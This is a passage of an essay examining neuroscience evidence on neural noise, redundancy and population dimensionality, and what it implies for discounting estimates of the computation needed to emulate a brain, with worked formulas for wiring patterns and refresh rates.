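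These were fairly ordinary MT neurons, but each was tested with the stimulus that suited it best. Any one stimulus suits most neurons less well. Britten and colleagues simulated this mismatch by weakening each neuron's response to the motion by a random amount, to as little as a tenth of its recorded strength. A typical neuron's threshold then rose to more than twice the monkey's. Most earlier studies had not matched the stimulus to the neuron, and had generally found that only the best neurons came close to the animal's performance.

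The long viewing time probably also favoured the neurons. Counting a neuron's spikes for two seconds instead of half a second roughly halves its threshold, so if the monkey decided early, the comparison gave the neuron extra time. Britten and colleagues had considered this, and found that monkeys and people did better with longer viewing, up to the full two seconds. But Cohen and Newsome (2009), in *Estimates of the contribution of single neurons to perception depend on timescale*, repeated the experiment with monkeys that could answer as soon as they were ready, and counted spikes only over the time the decision took. They concluded that the long stimulus had made neurons look too sensitive relative to monkeys. The mice that judged tilted stripes fit this pattern, since single units outperformed them only when the stripes stayed on for two seconds.

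Even if one neuron matches the monkey, it could be one of thousands that carry the same information. Britten and colleagues simulated decisions based on pools of their neurons. If the neurons were independent, a pool of 16 would have had a threshold one quarter of the monkeys'. The monkeys must therefore have relied on only a few independent signals, which could come from a few neurons or from a large pool with correlated responses. When the simulation included poorly matched neurons and a correlation of about 0.5, any pool of more than about 50 neurons performed like a monkey. Zohary and colleagues later measured a correlation of only 0.12, so correlation can't be the whole explanation. The experiment is evidence only that a well-matched neuron is not very noisy over two seconds, and not evidence against redundancy, which Britten and colleagues offered as one possible explanation of their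 result.

### Flies, retinas and strokes

Zheng and Meister see "precious little evidence for duplication of essentially identical neurons". In the fruit fly, many types of neuron exist in just two copies, one on each side of the brain. A fly can therefore steer through the air without averaging over dozens of copies of these cells, which suggests that biological noise does not force every nervous system to duplicate its neurons. But a fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, too few for many copies of each. A human has over 400,000 times as many, so the fly is a poor guide to how a brain that large uses its neurons.

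One might also object that flies are cheap and short-lived, so evolution can rely on spare flies instead of spare neurons. Zheng and Meister answer with the primate retina, where a single neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field, with very little overlap. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. Cells of one type perform the same calculation on different parts of the image, much as a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image-recognition program, applies one small set of weights at every position. Sharing the weights saves storage, but the computer still has to do the arithmetic at every position, so this sort of repetition does not by itself justify a discount on operations. (In 2019, Meister did think that a model of the retina could exploit such regularities and avoid simulating every cell.)

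The lack of copies is compatible with the roughly tenfold overlap that Puchalla and colleagues estimated in salamanders. It is less clear that the retina is a good guide to the cortex. By Zheng and Meister's figures, about a million fibres leave each eye, while the primary visual cortex has 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each. That makes a billion neurons, or about 500 per fibre. The review *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* lists this expansion among the main criticisms of the theory that the brain minimises redundancy, and replies that the cortex has to operate on information as well as encode it, so the extra neurons may be doing extra work. But the optic nerve limits how many fibres can leave the eye, so the retina's sparing use of cells does not show that the cortex uses them as sparingly, least of all in the areas for planning and reasoning, which are much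 further from the senses.

Their last example is that a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in part of the visual field. They infer that the brain has no redundancy to protect it from one of its most common injuries. But a stroke kills all the cells in a patch of tissue, and any copies of a neuron would probably be close to it, because the visual cortex is laid out as a map of the visual field. Each module occupies about half a square millimetre, so a stroke two millimetres across would destroy about six. The person would lose the same part of the visual field whether each module held 100,000 different neurons or 1,000 copies of each of 100 neurons.

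The effects of strokes show that the brain has no spare copies elsewhere of the neurons they destroy. But copies that average out noise would work best side by side, where short connections can link them to the same inputs and outputs. A test for such copies would have to remove scattered neurons instead of a whole patch. If 1,000 neurons with independent noise encoded the same variable, losing 100 of them at random would increase the error in their average by only about 5 per cent.

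Zheng and Meister are more open to redundancy in synapses. They estimate that 10¹⁴ synapses, at five bits each, could store about 50 terabytes. A person's genes contain at most 0.8 gigabytes, and taking in 10 bits per second for a century without sleep would add less than 4 gigabytes. The capacity is therefore about 10,000 times what the brain needs to store, which in their view leaves room for inefficient storage or "massive redundancy". This may not justify greatly lowering Carlsmith's estimate, even though his method counts spikes at synapses. Zheng and Meister assume that people learn no faster than they can show by their behaviour, and a brain that could be described in 5 gigabytes might still take just as many operations to run.

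### The effect of one extra spike

The best direct argument that the cortex is noisy comes from *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010). Variable responses could be noise, or they could carry information that the experimenter doesn't know about. London and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking what happens when one neuron fires one extra spike.

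Researchers recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, the area that receives signals from the whiskers, and estimated that one extra spike causes about 28 additional spikes among the cells it reaches. If each of those had the same effect, there would be nearly 800 more at the next step. Something must stop this growth, since cortical activity does not constantly run out of control, but by then the pattern of activity differs from what it would have been without the extra spike. Small chance events, such as a synapse failing to release its chemicals, would have similar effects.

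London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus, which is equivalent to four to nine typical incoming spikes arriving together. A brain with this much noise could compute reliably if it used firing rates, or if many neurons fired together and produced large, sudden jumps in voltage. London and colleagues rarely saw such jumps and concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly firing rates. This supports Meister's 2019 view, because reading a rate quickly requires many neurons.

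However, a population can be highly sensitive to single spikes and still produce an accurate estimate, as the coordinated network that Boerlin and colleagues designed does. An extra spike in that network makes similar neurons fire less, whereas London and colleagues detected an increase in firing nearby. That increase counts against such tight coordination, at least in the tissue they recorded.

Single neurons can also affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex moved a whisker, and stimulating one in the barrel cortex made the animal respond weakly but detectably. Amplification may explain how one cell among tens of thousands can have any effect. Such effects would be surprising if the cells were all interchangeable and only their average activity over a few large groups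 mattered.

### Variability that tracks movement

Some of what looks like noise comes from things that experimenters don't measure. Zheng and Meister give the example of a monkey that has an itch on its head while it watches moving dots. A neuron that responds to both the itch and the dots will fire differently each time the same dots appear, even if it is perfectly reliable.

In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) tested how much of the variability they could explain in this way. They trained mice to locate a pole with a single whisker, filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames a second, and recorded from 31 neurons in the part of the barrel cortex that receives its signals. They measured variability with the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. A Poisson process, in which spikes occur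 at random, has a Fano factor of 1, and a higher value means the neuron is more variable than that.

| How they counted spikes | Average Fano factor |
|---|---|
| Over the whole time the pole was within reach | 6.57 |
| In the 38 milliseconds or so after each touch | 1.37 |
| In the best 10 milliseconds after each touch | 0.73 |
| In the best 10 milliseconds, comparing only similar touches | 0.54 |

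Most of the variation in these neurons' firing arose because the mouse touched the pole at different times, and a different number of times, on each trial. An experimenter who knew only when the pole was within reach would have thought the neurons far noisier than a Poisson process. In simulations based on the recordings, 15 of the roughly 1,600 neurons in this part of the cortex were enough to detect 95 per cent of touches within 10 milliseconds.

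Hires and colleagues describe the responses as almost noiseless, but the Fano factor can't establish that. Suppose a neuron fires once on seven out of ten identical touches and not at all on the other three. Its Fano factor is 0.3, the lowest possible for that average, even if it misses touches at random. Three such neurons, if independent, would all miss the same touch less than 3 per cent of the time. Averaging would still help, but a mouse would not need hundreds of neurons just to detect a touch. If the other neurons are useful, they must contribute something else, and Hires and colleagues found that the responses also varied with the speed and force of the touch.

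London and colleagues found a lot of noise in the same area of the cortex, but both findings could be right. A touch makes many neurons fire almost at once, which could produce the kind of large, sudden input that London and colleagues said would overcome the noise. The periods just after a touch took up only about 15 per cent of the time that the mice spent exploring, so the neurons could be reliable then and noisy otherwise. Hires and colleagues also chose a favourable place to look for reliable neurons, layer 4, because nearly all its long-range input comes from the senses. In the deeper layer 5, only 24 per cent of spikes followed a touch, compared with 71 per cent in layer 4. Hires and colleagues suspect that the remaining spikes reflect inputs they did not observe, but these spikes could also be noise.

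Other recordings suggest that movement affects much more of the brain. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that seemingly random activity partly tracked the animal's behavior, including its facial movements. The same year, Simon Musall and colleagues reported that movements unrelated to the task explained much of the variation in neural activity between trials while mice made decisions. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* describes large signals in monkey MT that relate to performing the task but are separate from the neurons' representation of motion. Some of the apparent noise in the earlier MT experiments may have been such signals.

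Goris, Ziemba and colleagues (2018) discuss a model that combines real noise with hidden signals. In this model, a visual neuron fires like a Poisson process, but slow changes unrelated to the stimulus multiply its firing rate by a factor called the gain. If the average count is m, and the gain averages 1 with a variance of v, then

variance of the count = m + vm²

The first term is the variance due to chance, and the second is the variance due to changes in gain. If v is 0.1 and the neuron fires 20 spikes on average, the terms are 20 and 40, so changes in gain account for two thirds of the variance. If it fires only one spike on average, the terms are 1 and 0.1, so chance accounts for nearly all the variance. Measuring an animal's internal state may therefore explain most of the variation over several seconds but very little over a tenth of a second, which is often all the time an animal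 has to act. A brain made of such neurons would still need to average over many of them.

Hidden signals shrink a discount based on noise in two ways. Suppose 10,000 neurons represent a heading, and the group is thought to be that large because each neuron is noisy. If half of each neuron's variance turns out to be a movement signal that the rest of the brain can recognise and subtract, 5,000 neurons would give the accuracy thought to require 10,000, and noise would no longer explain the other 5,000. The group would also represent the movement. If the movement signal had ten independent components, a program would have to replace the 10,000 neurons with 11 numbers instead of one, or one for about every 900 neurons.

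## How many variables a population carries

A group of 10,000 neurons that represented a heading and ten components of movement would carry 11 variables. With a real group, nobody knows in advance which variables to look for, so researchers estimate how many there are from the number of independent ways the group's activity varies. This number is called the population's dimensionality.

### Counting dimensions

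Suppose the firing rates of three neurons are always in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. On a graph with one axis for each neuron, their joint activity at any moment is a point, such as (1, 2, 3) or (4, 8, 12), and all the points lie on one line. The activity has one dimension, because a single number, the position along the line, gives all three rates. If the third neuron began to vary independently, the points would spread over a plane, and each would take two numbers to describe. A neural manifold is the line, plane or curved surface that contains a population's activity.

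Because real neurons are noisy, the points form a cloud that is longer in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on, until there are as many directions as neurons. The list of variances is the spectrum. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, summarise it with a widely used measure, the participation ratio:

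D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

where λ₁ is the variance in the first direction, λ₂ the variance in the second, and so on. For the three neurons on a line, only λ₁ is above zero, so D is 1. If the three variances are equal, D is 9/3, or 3. If they are 8, 1 and 1, D is 100/66, or about 1.5.

Squaring the variances gives most of the weight to the largest ones. Another common measure is the number of directions needed to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 75 per cent. For 10,000 neurons, the two measures can differ greatly.

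| Spectrum | Participation ratio | Directions holding 75% of the variance | Directions with any variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal variances, the rest zero | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Variance of the nth direction proportional to 1/n | 58 | about 870 | 10,000 |
| Half the variance in 16 equal directions, half spread evenly over the rest | 64 | about 5,000 | 10,000 |
| All variances equal | 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

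Neither measure distinguishes variables from noise. Ten thousand equally noisy, independent neurons would have a participation ratio of 10,000 even if they represented nothing.

### The evidence for about ten variables

Carlsmith's figure of about ten variables for local networks of thousands of neurons comes from Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who were summarizing earlier experiments. That is about 100 neurons per variable in a network of 1,000 neurons, and about 1,000 per variable in a network of 10,000.

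Some estimates are even lower. Zheng and Meister note that researchers often reduce the activity of millions of neurons to two or three variables when they study the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions and planning, or the motor cortex, which controls movement. These researchers typically find that the activity follows a simple path through that two- or three-dimensional space.

Most such findings come from recordings of far fewer neurons than the area contains. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* tests whether this matters, using recordings from monkey visual cortex and simulated networks. The researchers used factor analysis, which separates the variation that neurons share from the variation private to each. Tens of neurons were enough to identify the main patterns of shared activity, and these patterns also held in larger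 parts of the network. But in the recordings, the number of shared dimensions kept rising as the researchers added neurons and trials. A small recording can therefore reveal the largest variables but cannot rule out others.

The best evidence that a large recording carries ten variables is a conference presentation by Abdelaleem, Wood and colleagues, *A Nonlinear Information-Theoretic Approach Reveals the Low Dimensionality of Visual Neural Codes*. They randomly divided more than 10,000 recorded V1 neurons into two halves and used artificial neural networks to compress the activity into a few numbers. The information they measured between the two halves increased little when they allowed more than about ten numbers.

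They attribute other researchers' higher estimates to linear methods, which can describe a curved manifold only by adding more flat directions. For example, if many head-direction neurons have evenly spaced, bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, their noiseless activity has a participation ratio of about 14. Halving the width of the curves raises the ratio to about 28. Yet in both cases, a computer could calculate every neuron's firing rate from a single number, the heading.

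However, nonlinear compression can make a population look too simple. In the extreme case, each image in an experiment could be represented by a single number, but recovering the neurons' responses from those numbers would take a huge table. The test that Abdelaleem and colleagues used also depends on information that the two halves share, so a variable that only a few neurons represent might add too little for the test to detect.

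### Simple tasks

Zheng and Meister suspect that low dimensionality in areas close to behaviour is partly an artefact of the experiments. A mouse may choose repeatedly between the same two stimuli, or a monkey may move a lever in a few directions. The researchers may then average the recordings over many trials, so the resulting activity can hardly be more complex than the task.

They illustrate this with an imaginary history of research on V1 in which scientists only ever showed monkeys a large propeller that occasionally reversed direction. Most neurons would respond, two dimensions would capture much of their activity, and the scientists could decode which way the propeller was turning. But they would have missed nearly everything that V1 does, including the fact that each neuron responds to its own small part of the visual field.

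Outside the laboratory, people switch between tasks several times a second. A memory champion looking through a deck of cards recognises one, stores it, works it into a story and moves on to the next within about a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person performs thousands of such "microtasks" in a day. If a population used ten dimensions for each of 100 tasks, with no overlap, it would use 1,000 in total, but researchers studying any single task would find only ten.

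Peiran Gao, Surya Ganguli and colleagues (2017) derived such a limit in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*. If neurons' responses change smoothly as the task changes, the dimensionality cannot be much greater than the number of clearly different situations in the task. For example, if a monkey reaches in any direction for 600 milliseconds, and the activity changes substantially only over 150 milliseconds or 90 degrees, there are four distinct periods and four distinct directions. The activity then has at most about 16 dimensions, whether researchers record 100 neurons or a million. If they measured about 16, they would learn how simple the task was, but not how many variables the population could carry in other tasks. Measuring only two would be more informative, because the task allowed for about 16.

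*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* reports evidence that areas throughout the cortex use nearly all the dimensions that an experiment allows. The researchers divided the experimental conditions into two groups in different ways and counted how many of these divisions a simple linear decoder could reproduce. With eight conditions, for example, there are 35 ways to make two groups of four. If the activity lay along a line, the decoder could reproduce only one of them, the split between the lower four and the upper four. In every area, the proportion it could reproduce was close to the maximum. This is evidence that a population carries more than two or three variables, but it isn't evidence that a population carries thousands, because eight conditions can fill at most seven dimensions.

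### Natural images and the power law

In a study published in *Nature* in 2019, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues showed mice about 2,800 natural images instead of simple stimuli. They recorded about 10,000 V1 neurons at once and showed every image twice to separate responses to the image from activity that did not repeat. The variance along the nth direction was roughly proportional to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. By this rule, the first ten of the 10,000 directions hold 30 per cent of the variance that the images cause, and the first 1,000 hold 76 per cent.

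Stringer and colleagues also gave a reason for this rule. A spectrum that falls slowly is efficient, because neurons that respond differently can convey more. But they proved that if it falls too slowly, tiny changes in an image cause large changes in the activity. To avoid this when stimuli vary in d independent ways, the exponent must eventually be at least 1 + 2/d. For stripes that vary only in angle, d is 1, so the exponent must be at least 3. For natural images, d is very large, so the minimum is close to 1, which is about the exponent they measured. Experiments with simpler sets of images produced steeper spectra, as the theory predicts.

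Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, dispute the measurement. Stringer and colleagues had found the main directions in noisy data and then measured how much of the variance along them repeated. Noise can tilt those directions away from the ones along which responses to images vary most, which distorts the spectrum. Pospisil and Pillow instead estimated averages of powers of the variances, which doesn't require finding the directions, and then fitted a spectrum to those averages. In simulations with realistic noise, their method recovered the correct exponent, while the original method underestimated it.

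In the same seven recordings, the corrected exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten directions and about 1.2 after that. The first ten still hold about 30 per cent of the variance, but the remaining variance is concentrated in fewer directions. On average, 357 directions account for 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 902 for an exponent of 1. Yet the participation ratio is 1.68 times as high, because the first ten variances are more nearly equal. For 10,000 neurons, this implies a ratio of nearly 100 instead of 58. The correction therefore lowers one measure of V1's dimensionality and raises the other. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, the version published in November 2025, describes the result as "substantially lower-dimensional".

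Pospisil and Pillow regard the ten main directions as a sign of redundancy, since many neurons must respond to the same features. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance in these directions was on average 7.7 times that of a typical neuron. This is probably an underestimate, because they could not determine the directions exactly. But 10,000 identical neurons with independent noise would raise the ratio by a factor of 10,000, so these neurons are far from identical, or they share a lot of noise, or both. Standard models of V1 explained less than a quarter of the variation in some of the main directions, so even where neurons clearly share a variable, a programmer who wanted to replace them with it might not know what it is.

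Evidence from other species is less direct. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* describes a power law that extends over nearly 10,000 dimensions in people looking at natural scenes. The same dimensions appear in different people, so they can't be noise specific to one brain. However, the study used brain scans that measure blood flow, and each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. The scans can therefore show that the visual cortex as a whole carries many variables, but not whether neighbouring cells are copies.

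### Recordings of up to a million neurons

The largest recording comes from Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling*. They filmed neurons across both halves of the mouse cortex with a microscope that scans many depths almost at once. To find reliable dimensions, they split the neurons into two sets, looked for patterns in one set that matched patterns in the other, and checked that the matches held at times they had not used to find them. The number of reliable dimensions kept rising with the number of neurons, with no sign of a limit.

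Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, reports that more than 90 per cent of the remaining dimensions contained reliable signals that neither behaviour nor the surroundings could explain. These signals might reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation. In Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, he recalls wondering why such a "redundant and metabolically costly scheme would have evolved", and concludes that researchers had misjudged how much the cortex represents because their recordings were small.

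A pattern can be reliable in this sense without being useful. If fluctuations in one brain area disturb neurons in both sets, the activity of the two sets will match even if the rest of the brain makes no use of the disturbance. Recording more neurons also makes weak patterns easier to detect, so the number detected could rise for a while even if the true number were fixed. A million neurons spread over the cortex belong to many areas with different functions, so their dimensionality may grow even if the neurons in each small patch are highly redundant.

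Dahmen and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used recordings of 125 to 520 neurons from the visual cortex of mice on a treadmill in front of a grey screen. They divided each of the 26 sessions into periods of fairly steady activity and calculated the participation ratio in each. It can also be written as

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

where N is the number of neurons and v measures how much the neurons differ in their variance. The average covariance between pairs is m, and s is the standard deviation of those covariances, both relative to the average variance of a neuron. As N grows, D approaches 1/(m² + s²).

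If m is 0.005 and s is 0.05, the limit is about 400. If s were zero, it would be 40,000. Positive and negative correlations may almost cancel in the average, but each still restricts how the population can vary. In the recordings, s was much larger than m, and the predicted dimensionality levelled off by a few thousand neurons, although it was still at least in the hundreds. To check that they could extrapolate from so few cells, Dahmen and colleagues made the same prediction from 275 neurons in the frontal cortex and found that it agreed well with a recording of 10,000.

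The formula also explains why dimensionality seems to grow without limit in small recordings. With these values of m and s, and neurons of equal variance, 10 neurons have 9.8 dimensions, 100 have 80, 1,000 have 284 and 10,000 have 381. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) reports that in small groups of neurons from the rat cortex, dimensionality grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and more slowly when the animal received a stimulus. Those results are compatible with a limit in larger groups.

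They are also compatible with Manley and colleagues' result, because the participation ratio gives little weight to small variances. If 16 dimensions hold half the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 64, even if the other half is spread over a million dimensions. Dahmen and colleagues point out that Manley and colleagues counted dimensions without weighting them by variance. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, a study of larval zebrafish that derives an upper limit on the participation ratio, also attributes the disagreement to method. There may be no real conflict, but in that case a limit on the participation ratio does not show that a population carries only that many variables.

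Dahmen and colleagues attribute the limit to interactions between neurons. In their model, D/N equals (1 − R²)², where R measures the strength of the connections within the network and activity becomes unstable at R = 1. They estimate that R is above 0.8 in 93 per cent of the periods they studied. The model gives about 8 neurons per dimension at R = 0.8 and about 28 at R = 0.9. Low dimensionality can therefore result from strong interactions and need not mean that the brain has made copies to overcome noise. Dimensionality can also change quickly, often differing by half its value between two periods in the same session.

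### Why few dimensions can still take a lot of computation

A population can have few dimensions because it holds the result of a long calculation. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each answer contains about ten bits, but the network uses 650,000 artificial neurons and more than a billion FLOPs to produce it. Someone who recorded only the answer would greatly underestimate the computation behind it.

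The work of computing a function often shows up as high dimensionality in the earlier stages of the network, but it does not have to. A function of ten variables, each with ten possible levels, has ten billion possible inputs. A computer may need only a few operations to evaluate a simple function of this kind, but if the function is complicated, thousands of neurons might each calculate a different part of it. All their activity would depend on the same ten variables, so a nonlinear method might correctly find only ten dimensions. A computer that stored those ten numbers would still have to calculate the function.

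Small variances can also matter, because a signal's importance depends on what other neurons do with it, while variance reflects how much and how often activity changes. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 neurons with a variance of 1 each, ten also trigger an escape. On one occasion in 1,000, these ten each fire three extra spikes. This adds a variance of about 0.09 in their shared direction, or less than 0.01 per cent of the total. A researcher who kept enough directions to hold 99 per cent of the variance could easily discard the one that triggers the escape.

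Some small dimensions may still have no effect on anything the animal does, and a computer could then omit them. Manley and colleagues found no immediate link to behaviour for most of the dimensions they detected. Finding out whether the brain uses those dimensions would require changing the activity in them and observing the effects.

### Neurons per dimension

The estimates imply very different numbers of neurons per variable. In the table, the participation ratios for V1 are for 10,000 neurons and follow from the exponents described above.

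| Source of the estimate | Neurons | Dimensions | Neurons per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wärnberg and Kumar, cited by Carlsmith | 1,000–10,000 | about 10 | 100–1,000 |
| Abdelaleem and colleagues, nonlinear method | over 10,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Stringer and colleagues' power law, participation ratio | 10,000 | 58 | 170 |
| Pospisil and Pillow, participation ratio | 10,000 | nearly 100 | about 100 |
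| Pospisil and Pillow, 75% of the variance | about 10,000 | 357 | 28 |
| Stringer and colleagues' power law, 75% of the variance | about 10,000 | 902 | 11 |
| Dahmen and colleagues, R between 0.8 and 0.9 | 10,000 | 360–1,300 | 8–28 |

The figures derived from Dahmen and colleagues include dimensions that contain only noise, which a computer would not need to reproduce, so they may understate the possible saving. The figures for 75 per cent of the variance omit a quarter of the response to the images, so they may overstate the saving. For the same V1 recordings, the result ranges from 11 neurons per dimension to about 1,000, depending on the measure.

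The number of neurons per variable can also depend on the size of the group. If every network of 1,000 neurons has its own ten variables, there are 100 neurons per variable at any larger scale, and a brain with 10¹¹ neurons has a billion variables. But if a measure of dimensionality levels off as the group grows, the number of neurons per dimension keeps rising. With a ceiling of 400 dimensions, it is 25 for a group of 10,000 neurons and 2,500 for a group of a million. Applying the 1/n rule to the whole brain would give a participation ratio of about 400 for 10¹¹ neurons. A brain could not run on 400 variables, so the participation ratio is the wrong basis for a discount at that scale.

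The discount can still be large even if the number of dimensions grows without limit, because the discount increases with the size of the group whenever dimensions grow less than proportionally with neurons. Suppose 10,000 neurons have 1,000 dimensions, or 10 neurons per dimension. If dimensions grow in proportion to neurons, a million neurons have 100,000 dimensions, and the ratio stays at 10. If dimensions grow with the square root of the number of neurons, a million neurons have only 10,000 dimensions, and the ratio rises to 100.

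The same difficulty affects Zheng and Meister's contrast between brain areas. They argue that V1 could have a million dimensions, one for each fibre of the optic nerve, because it receives the fibres' signals with little loss. Researchers often find two or three dimensions in the prefrontal cortex, which has about as many neurons as V1. Zheng and Meister doubt that two areas with such similar circuits could work so differently, and suggest that the prefrontal cortex may contain thousands of small modules, each for a different microtask.

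But V1 has about a billion neurons, so even a million dimensions would leave 1,000 neurons per dimension, matching the largest ratio in the table. These neurons need not be duplicates if they extract different features from the signals they receive, such as edges at different angles. A single number for each input fibre would preserve everything V1 received, but a computer would still have to compute those features.

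## From neurons per variable to a discount on operations

Even if researchers knew that every 100 neurons in the brain shared one variable, they could not say how many operations a computer would save by storing the variable instead. Carlsmith's method counts spikes arriving at synapses, so the saving also depends on where the neurons' inputs come from, how often they fire, and how often the computer has to recalculate the variable.

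### Three wiring patterns

If M neurons have K incoming synapses each and fire r times a second on average, they need MKr operations per second, at one operation per spike through synapse. Now replace each group of N neurons with one variable and recalculate it f times a second, its refresh rate. If each of the M/N variables depends on J others, a refresh takes J operations, and the digital version needs MJf/N operations per second. The discount is the first count divided by the second:

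discount = NKr/(Jf)

A group has NK incoming synapses in total. These may come from a few other groups or from many, so J can differ greatly between groups of the same size.

In block wiring, each neuron receives input from every member of K/N groups, and the rest of its group receives input from the same K/N groups, so the variable depends on only K/N others. In shared wiring, each neuron receives input from one member of each of K groups, and the rest of its group receives input from the same K groups, so the variable depends on K others. In scattered wiring, each neuron also receives input from one member of each of K groups, but no two neurons in its group share any of those groups, so the variable depends on NK others.

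The last two columns of the table use groups of 100 neurons, a firing rate of 1 Hz and a refresh rate of 100 Hz, or one refresh every 10 milliseconds. That interval roughly matches the 8 to 20 milliseconds over which a cortical neuron adds up its inputs.

| Wiring | Variables that each variable depends on | Discount | Example | 10¹⁴ operations per second become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | K/N | N²r/f | 100 | 10¹² |
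| Shared | K | Nr/f | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| Scattered | NK | r/f | 0.01 | 10¹⁶ |

With scattered wiring, merging the neurons would make the computer do 100 times as much work, so a programmer would keep the spikes. The earlier example of 100 head-direction neurons, in which the discount fell to 1 at a hundred updates a second, assumed shared wiring.

The discount is the number of spikes that one digital operation replaces. Two connected groups have N² synapses between them in block wiring, N in shared wiring and one in scattered wiring. If each synapse carries one spike a second, 10,000 synapses carry 100 spikes in the 10 milliseconds between refreshes, and one operation replaces them all. A single synapse at that rate carries a spike in only one interval out of 100, but the computer still performs an operation in every interval.

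These formulas treat all operations as equal. In the simplest model, a spike only adds a weight to a voltage, which takes one FLOP. A computer has to multiply a variable by its weight and then add the result, which takes two FLOPs and halves every discount in the table. But if each spike takes 100 FLOPs, Carlsmith's upper figure, and those FLOPs model details that average out over the group, the discounts are 50 times those in the table.

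Carlsmith also counts the calculations that determine when each neuron fires. If updating a variable takes about as many operations as updating a neuron, merging divides this part of the count by N, regardless of how the neurons are connected.

### How often to refresh a variable

The group of 100 neurons in the example fires one spike per refresh on average, which gives very little information about the value it represents. If the neurons are independent, representing a value to within 10 per cent takes about 100 spikes, which the group fires in about one second. A computer that only had to match that precision could refresh the variable once a second, and the discount would be 10,000 for block wiring, 100 for shared wiring and 1 for scattered wiring.

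For shared wiring, the discount is the number of spikes the group fires between refreshes. When Poisson neurons represent a value by averaging, that number is one divided by the square of the relative error. The discount is therefore 100 if the group reaches an error of 10 per cent between refreshes, and 10,000 if it reaches 1 per cent.

However, a brain also has to react quickly. If a predator appears, a group of nearly silent neurons may start firing within a few hundredths of a second, and a computer that updated the variable once a second could respond far too late.

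The computer can avoid most of these operations by recalculating a variable only when one of its inputs changes. Carlsmith's count already assumes that a synapse needs no operations until a spike arrives, so it is fair to treat digital variables the same way. The average number of changes per second then replaces f in the formulas. If the animal turns its head only a tenth of the time, and the heading needs 100 updates a second while it turns, the average is 10 a second. If other variables behave similarly, the discount is 1,000 for block wiring, 10 for shared wiring and 0.1 for scattered wiring.

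The number of changes depends on how precisely the computer stores the variable. A quantity that sweeps through its whole range once a second requires 10 updates per second if the computer distinguishes 10 levels, and 1,000 if it distinguishes 1,000. Updating only on change therefore saves the most operations when quantities are steady or need little precision. Neurons that represent a steady quantity by their firing rate have to keep firing, so their operation count does not fall.

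On real computers, overheads reduce this saving. SpiNNaker, a computer designed to simulate spiking neurons, processes a synapse only when it transmits a spike, but updates every neuron at each time step, usually one millisecond. Knight and Furber (2016), in *Synapse-Centric Mapping of Cortical Models to the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic Architecture*, measured 21 processor cycles for each spike at a synapse and 181 for each neuron update. A neuron with 8,000 synapses that each receive three spikes a second would take about 500,000 cycles a second for the spikes and 181,000 for the updates. Each fetch of a list of synapses from memory adds a fixed overhead. When each incoming spike reached only 20 per cent of the simulated neurons rather than all of them, the number of synaptic events a processor could handle fell from 6 million to 3.6 million a second.

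Graphics processors are worse suited to scattered events. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* points out that these processors reach their advertised speed only when multiplying full tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons are not connected, so a full table for the brain would be mostly zeros. The participant estimates that it would have 10¹⁵ entries and need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 100 updates a second, although only about 10¹⁴ spikes per second reach a synapse.

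### Evidence from the wiring of the cortex

Strict block wiring is unlikely in the cortex, because it requires every neuron in one group to connect to every neuron in another. Knight and Furber cite measurements in the rat cortex suggesting that a neuron receives input from at most about 20 per cent of the neurons in any population. They estimate that a cortical neuron has about 8,000 synapses on average, so at that density its inputs would be drawn from a population of 40,000 neurons.

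A block can be useful without being complete, though. If connections are random, the number of synapses between two groups of 100 neurons is on average 10,000 times the density. The table uses the same firing and refresh rates as before.

| Share of the source neurons that connect to a given neuron | Source neurons | Source groups | Synapses per connected pair of groups | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
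| 100% | 8,000 | 80 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1% | 800,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 80 million | 800,000 | about 1.6 | about 0.016 |

At a density of 20 per cent, merging reduces 10¹⁴ operations per second to 5 × 10¹². It also makes the remaining work better suited to a graphics processor, because the table of weights between groups has hardly any zeros. Almost every pair of groups is connected, although only one in five pairs of neurons is.

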